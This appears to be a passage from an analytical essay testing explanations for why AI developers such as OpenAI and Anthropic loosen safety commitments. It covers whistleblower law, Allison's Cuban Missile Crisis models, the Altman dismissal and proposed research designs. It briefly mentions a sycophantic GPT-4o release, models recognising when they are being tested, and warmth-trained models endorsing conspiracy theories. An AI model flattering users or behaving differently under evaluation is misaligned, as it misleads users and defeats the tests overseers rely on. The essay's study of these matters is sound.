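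Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. NASA can compare reports from many airlines and find dangers that no single crew would recognize. A similar system might have helped an employee in Wang's position, if her account is accurate.

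OpenAI responded to Robinson by saying it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. By Hirschman's reasoning, that work may be harder without him, although outsiders learned more from his essay than they would have from another system card.

### What whistleblower law protects

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal.

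California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

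The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would probably qualify, but a product engineer who noticed the same danger might not. Other California law protects employees in any job who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. The act covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover conversations with METR, posts on X, or essays in The Atlantic. The act might have protected the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives if they believed the lack of monitoring created a catastrophic danger, but it wouldn't have required the executives to agree with them.

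If the three dismissed researchers sued under the act, they would first have to show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A court could therefore demand details that OpenAI hasn't made public. But if OpenAI dismissed them only for how they spoke to METR, this protection probably wouldn't apply.

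The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Unlike the California act, it can protect someone who goes public, for example when authorities fail to act on a report or the danger is imminent. It mainly helps people who work in Europe. US Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, proposed federal protection for people who report AI security weaknesses or violations of law.

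The California act also requires large developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform its officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. Employees can use the channel to get a warning past a manager who would have shortened it or closed the ticket, but quarterly updates to directors may still be too slow. If a member of the team that saw the first signs in late May had used such a channel, OpenAI's directors might not have heard until late August, six weeks after its models reached Hugging Face.

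## Explanations that do not depend on internal divisions

When OpenAI's executives rejected the warning about monitoring because testing had to stay on schedule, they may have been putting the product group's goal ahead of the safety group's. They may also have feared losing customers to a competitor, trusted their own judgement that the risk was small, or had no good way to know how large it was. Any of these could have led to the same reply, so a case that fits the theory of divided subunits may fit a rival explanation just as well.

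### One crisis, three explanations

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) made this problem famous among political scientists. In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Allison compared people who explain such decisions to someone watching a chess game on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. The moves may come from one player with a plan, from several organizations that each move their own pieces by routine, or from several players who bargain over every move.

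One explanation of the US blockade of Cuba treats the government as a single rational actor that weighed six options, from doing nothing to invading, and picked the best. It chose a blockade because that was firm, left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and relied on the navy's strength close to home.

An explanation based on organizational routine starts with what each agency could offer. Officials decided on 4 October to photograph western Cuba, but the successful flight came ten days later, partly because the CIA and the Air Force argued over whose pilot should fly. When President Kennedy's advisers asked about a limited air strike, the Air Force planned for as many as 500 sorties. It had classed the missiles as "mobile" and assumed a small attack might miss some. Civilian experts later worked out that moving the missiles would take six days, but by then Kennedy had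 chosen the blockade.

The third explanation is internal politics. Kennedy at first wanted an air strike. His brother Robert Kennedy, his defense secretary Robert McNamara and his adviser Theodore Sorensen all favoured a blockade, and he trusted them more than he trusted the supporters of a strike.

Allison took the ideas of sequential attention and quasi-resolution of conflict from Cyert and March, so the subunit account of AI companies combines his explanations based on routine and politics. OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o the day before Google's conference fits all three of his explanations. The company may have made a calculated choice to launch before a rival, its testing routine may have had to fit the time left, or the product group may have won an argument.

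*Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) objected that a president chooses the main players, sets the rules and can dismiss people who disagree. McNamara ran the Defense Department yet took a more peaceful position than the military, which contradicts Allison's maxim that "where you stand depends on where you sit". Kennedy also vetoed his advisers' decision to bomb an anti-aircraft base. Krasner thought blaming the bureaucracy gave leaders an excuse for their failures. AI executives who blame conflicting metrics for a bad launch make the same excuse, although they could have chosen different metrics.

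Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, asked why a president would bargain with people he can fire. He may have to if they have allies outside the administration or know things he doesn't. They also thought Allison had made organizations look clumsy by comparing them with a perfectly rational person. An organization can do much better than one ordinary person. The US Navy, for example, had several teams work independently on a key part of the Polaris missile. If three such teams each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%.

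Bendor and Hammond's most damaging criticism was that Allison's political model had too many variables to explain anything. Bernstein argued in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book still didn't explain the crisis or resolve some of the original conceptual problems.

The subunit account can also fit any outcome if its supporters count every launch as a victory for the product group and every delay as a victory for the safety group. A stricter version predicts that after a shift in staff, budgets or reporting lines, safety commitments will change in the direction favoured by the group that gained.

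OpenAI reorganizes too often to be a good test of the subunit account. Together, the three-month periods after each of the five changes to its safety teams cover about 13 of the 29 months from May 2024 to October 2026, so a policy change on a random date would have a 45% chance of falling within one. The framework revision of April 2025 falls outside these periods. The slowdown of August 2026 came a month after OpenAI put safety under a research leader, but the company became more cautious, the opposite of what the subunit account would predict.

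### Competition and investor pressure

If competition drives safety commitments, companies with different structures should weaken them at about the same time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the pressure to do so. A developer that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival. Many of the people harmed by AI are not the developer's customers, so it bears only part of the harm from launching too early. Governments face a similar choice when they see AI as a contest between countries.

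Trout (2025) adds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that competitors can benefit from one another's safety research, which reduces each company's incentive to pay for it. This argument doesn't depend on how a company divides its work, since a company with a single employee would have the same reduced incentive. Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in finding that the market provides too little safety.

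Competition can also increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. The agencies use the model to answer customers and lose money if it gives bad legal advice about cancellations. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies can pay for further safety training before they compete for customers.

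Suppose $1 million of safety work by the developer would save the agencies $1.5 million. If bargaining gives the developer half of that saving through higher fees, it recovers only $750,000, so it doesn't do the work, even though the developer and agencies together would gain $500,000. The agencies, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others.

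Tsoy's main model has only one developer and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it can't show how a race between OpenAI and Anthropic affects protection against biological weapons. But it suggests that competition should weaken safeguards against harm to outsiders more than safeguards against faults that paying customers notice and dislike.

The framework revisions partly support the competition account. OpenAI and Anthropic divide authority over releases differently, yet both now let their standards depend on what rivals do. Anthropic also named competition as a reason for its change. The timing fits less well, since the two revisions came ten months apart rather than at the same time, and a window that long would include almost any two policy changes in this industry.

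Competition alone is less able to explain the events of late 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed its next training run even though the leading companies were still only months apart. Investors may have come to see incidents as a financial risk, as some did with OpenAI's erotic chatbot. But investor pressure could then explain both haste and caution, so it predicts neither unless someone specifies beforehand which one investors want.

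### The week OpenAI dismissed its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman returned after five days.

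OpenAI's official account of Altman's removal contradicts the many people who saw it as a fight between those who wanted to slow down and those who wanted to sell products. A board committee hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors had lost trust in Altman, and their decision didn't arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. WilmerHale also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and hadn't expected to destabilize the company. It concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

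Testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 gave more detail about the loss of trust. Reuters reported that Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". He confirmed that Altman's conduct included setting executives against one another. His document was 52 pages long, and he later regretted his part in the dismissal and voted to bring Altman back, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, described Altman telling one person one thing and another "completely the opposite".

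Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The trial setting also calls for caution, because Musk owns a competitor and his lawyers used former colleagues' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, as reported in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

If Murati is right, a leader can create conflict that looks like a clash between subunits. If the leader tells a safety researcher that tests come first and tells a product manager that the release date is fixed, the two will quarrel even if the company judges them by the same metrics. Replacing the leader should then reduce the conflict, but if the subunits' conflicting metrics were the cause, it would continue until the company changed them.

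The episode also shows the limits of a leader's power. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last, because the staff could leave together for a single employer. At most about 70 employees didn't sign the letter, so the dispute can't have divided the company neatly into safety and product groups. The crisis also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. The outcome fits Cyert and March's idea of the firm as a coalition, but here the coalition consisted of employees and investors, and departments played little visible part.

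Individual leaders' decisions explain some other cases better than internal divisions do. Zuckerberg required that fixes not reduce engagement, Musk seems to have decided how small xAI's safety team would be, and Altman announced erotic chats without warning his staff. But the erotic chatbot never launched, so Altman's wishes better explain why OpenAI began the project than why it stopped.

The leadership account can also become impossible to disprove. If the chief executive makes a decision, the leader is clearly responsible, and if subordinates make it, by Krasner's reasoning the leader is at fault for not paying attention. A better test would compare a company's standards before and after it changed chief executives. But Altman has run OpenAI since 2019, apart from those five days, and Amodei has run Anthropic since its founding in 2021, so neither company can be tested this way. OpenAI's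 standards have changed considerably under Altman. He may have changed his mind, but his character alone can't explain the changes.

### When colleagues think alike

People in different departments may also make the same choice because they believe the same things. Bendor and Hammond cite Robert Art's finding that the president's advisers agreed on using force in Korea and the Dominican Republic, so bargaining between them explains little about those decisions. Krasner expected such agreement because leaders appoint people who share their values.

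Staff at an AI company may believe that others will build powerful AI regardless of what their company does, so a careful company should stay at the frontier. Anthropic gave a similar argument for ending its promise to pause. A safety researcher who accepts this argument might support a looser commitment without any pressure from the product group. The belief can become more common among staff because people who reject it are less likely to join and more likely to leave.

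Trout lists overconfident, optimistic founders among the reasons a young industry may take too little care. Someone who thought the danger was unmanageable would be unlikely to start an AI company, so founders probably underestimate the risk more often than other experts do. Underestimating the risk would weaken safety commitments even without competition or conflict between departments.

A survey could distinguish shared beliefs from local rationality by asking staff at two companies how likely the next model is to cause a serious accident. If everyone at one company says about 1% and everyone at the other says about 4%, the company matters more than the department. If product staff at both companies say about 1% and safety staff at both say about 4%, the department matters more. The second result could still reflect who chooses safety work rather than how companies judge that work, so the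 survey should also follow people who change departments.

The public disagreements at OpenAI suggest that people there don't agree on everything. But a few resignations and dismissals don't show what most employees believe, and some of those who left still shared the company's assumption that it should build the technology.

### When nobody knows the risk

Even a unified company with excellent intentions can make a bad decision, such as releasing a flawed model, because the evidence is poor. Bengio and colleagues write that tests before release don't reliably predict how models behave in use, and that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet did about as well as other models on standard benchmarks.

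Uncertainty alone should make companies too careless in some cases and too cautious in others, and their standards should change as evidence arrives. Anthropic's safeguards fit this pattern, since the company made them too strict at first and then relaxed some of them. If conflict between groups is the cause, mistakes should mostly favor whichever goals the company measures best. For example, if ten decisions turned out badly and errors in both directions were equally likely, there would be only a 5.5% chance that eight or more had been too lax.

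That comparison would need a complete list of mistakes, and the careless ones are easier to see. A launch that goes wrong causes an incident, but nobody can observe that a cancelled launch would have been harmless. The problem is worse when several developers work on similar models. If five companies each independently have a 20% chance of badly underestimating a danger, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. That company is likely to launch first, even if the industry judges risks correctly on average.

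Inconclusive tests also don't determine whether executives launch or wait. OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, but prepared extra safeguards in biology before it knew whether its models had reached the "High" level. The possible harm was much greater in biology, which could justify the different treatment. But biology also had a written threshold and staff responsible for it, while the main data on the chatbot's personality came from users who liked it. The subunit account can therefore explain how a company responds to uncertainty, even when it can't explain why the uncertainty exists.

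### How the evidence exaggerates conflict

Most of what outsiders know about these companies comes from sources that favour stories of conflict. An employee has little reason to leak a message in which everyone agreed, and a reporter has little reason to publish it. Suppose a company makes 200 decisions a year and its groups seriously disagree about ten of them. If outsiders learn of half the disputed decisions but only 1% of the others, they will hear of about seven decisions, five of them disputed. Conflict will appear in about 70% of the decisions they know about, although it occurred in only 5% of all the decisions the company made.

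Former employees, many of whom left after a dispute, aren't a random sample of staff. Colleagues who thought the company handled safety well may stay and say nothing. OpenAI's old agreements with departing staff may have had the opposite effect by silencing people with serious complaints.

Companies also choose what to disclose. O'Brien and Hadero noted that OpenAI didn't release the full WilmerHale report, so outsiders can't check whether the summary describes safety concerns fairly. Bengio and colleagues found little outside assessment of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks, and no standard audits. A company can therefore publish a procedure that suggests internal harmony without revealing how often its staff use it.

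These problems get worse over time. Allison warned that each participant in a decision knows only a small part of it and that memories soon change. The witnesses in Musk's lawsuit described events from two and a half years earlier, after some had left the company and all had read years of press coverage. Documents written at the time avoid this problem but often leave out the bargaining, so historians need both documents and testimony.

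Better records could separate the explanations, especially if researchers stated their predictions before seeing them.

| Record or study | Result that would support the subunit account | Result that would support a rival |
|---|---|---|
| All release decisions for a year, with each group's advice written before the meeting | Advice follows each group's measures, and groups that gain staff or budget win more often | The groups usually agree, or the chief executive often overrules them all |
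| Standards at several companies before and after the same competitor's launch | Companies with different structures respond differently | They all loosen their standards within weeks |
| Standards before and after an unplanned change of chief executive | Little changes while the groups and measures stay the same | Standards change although the groups and measures don't |
| Each group's forecasts of harm, compared with what happened | Errors lean towards the group's own goal | Errors are equally common in both directions |
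| The same test results given to reviewers who are randomly told to answer for growth or for safety | The two sets of reviewers recommend different things | Their recommendations are about the same |

The experiment with reviewers would be the easiest, because researchers could use invented test results and wouldn't need access to company secrets. It would show whether a measure can change a recommendation, but not whether one changed a particular launch. To find that out, researchers would need records of a year of release decisions, including routine ones. An evaluator inside a company could collect them, but staff may write their advice more carefully if they expect outsiders to read it. Agreeing to keep the records sealed for several years could reduce this problem, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the next model couldn't wait that long.
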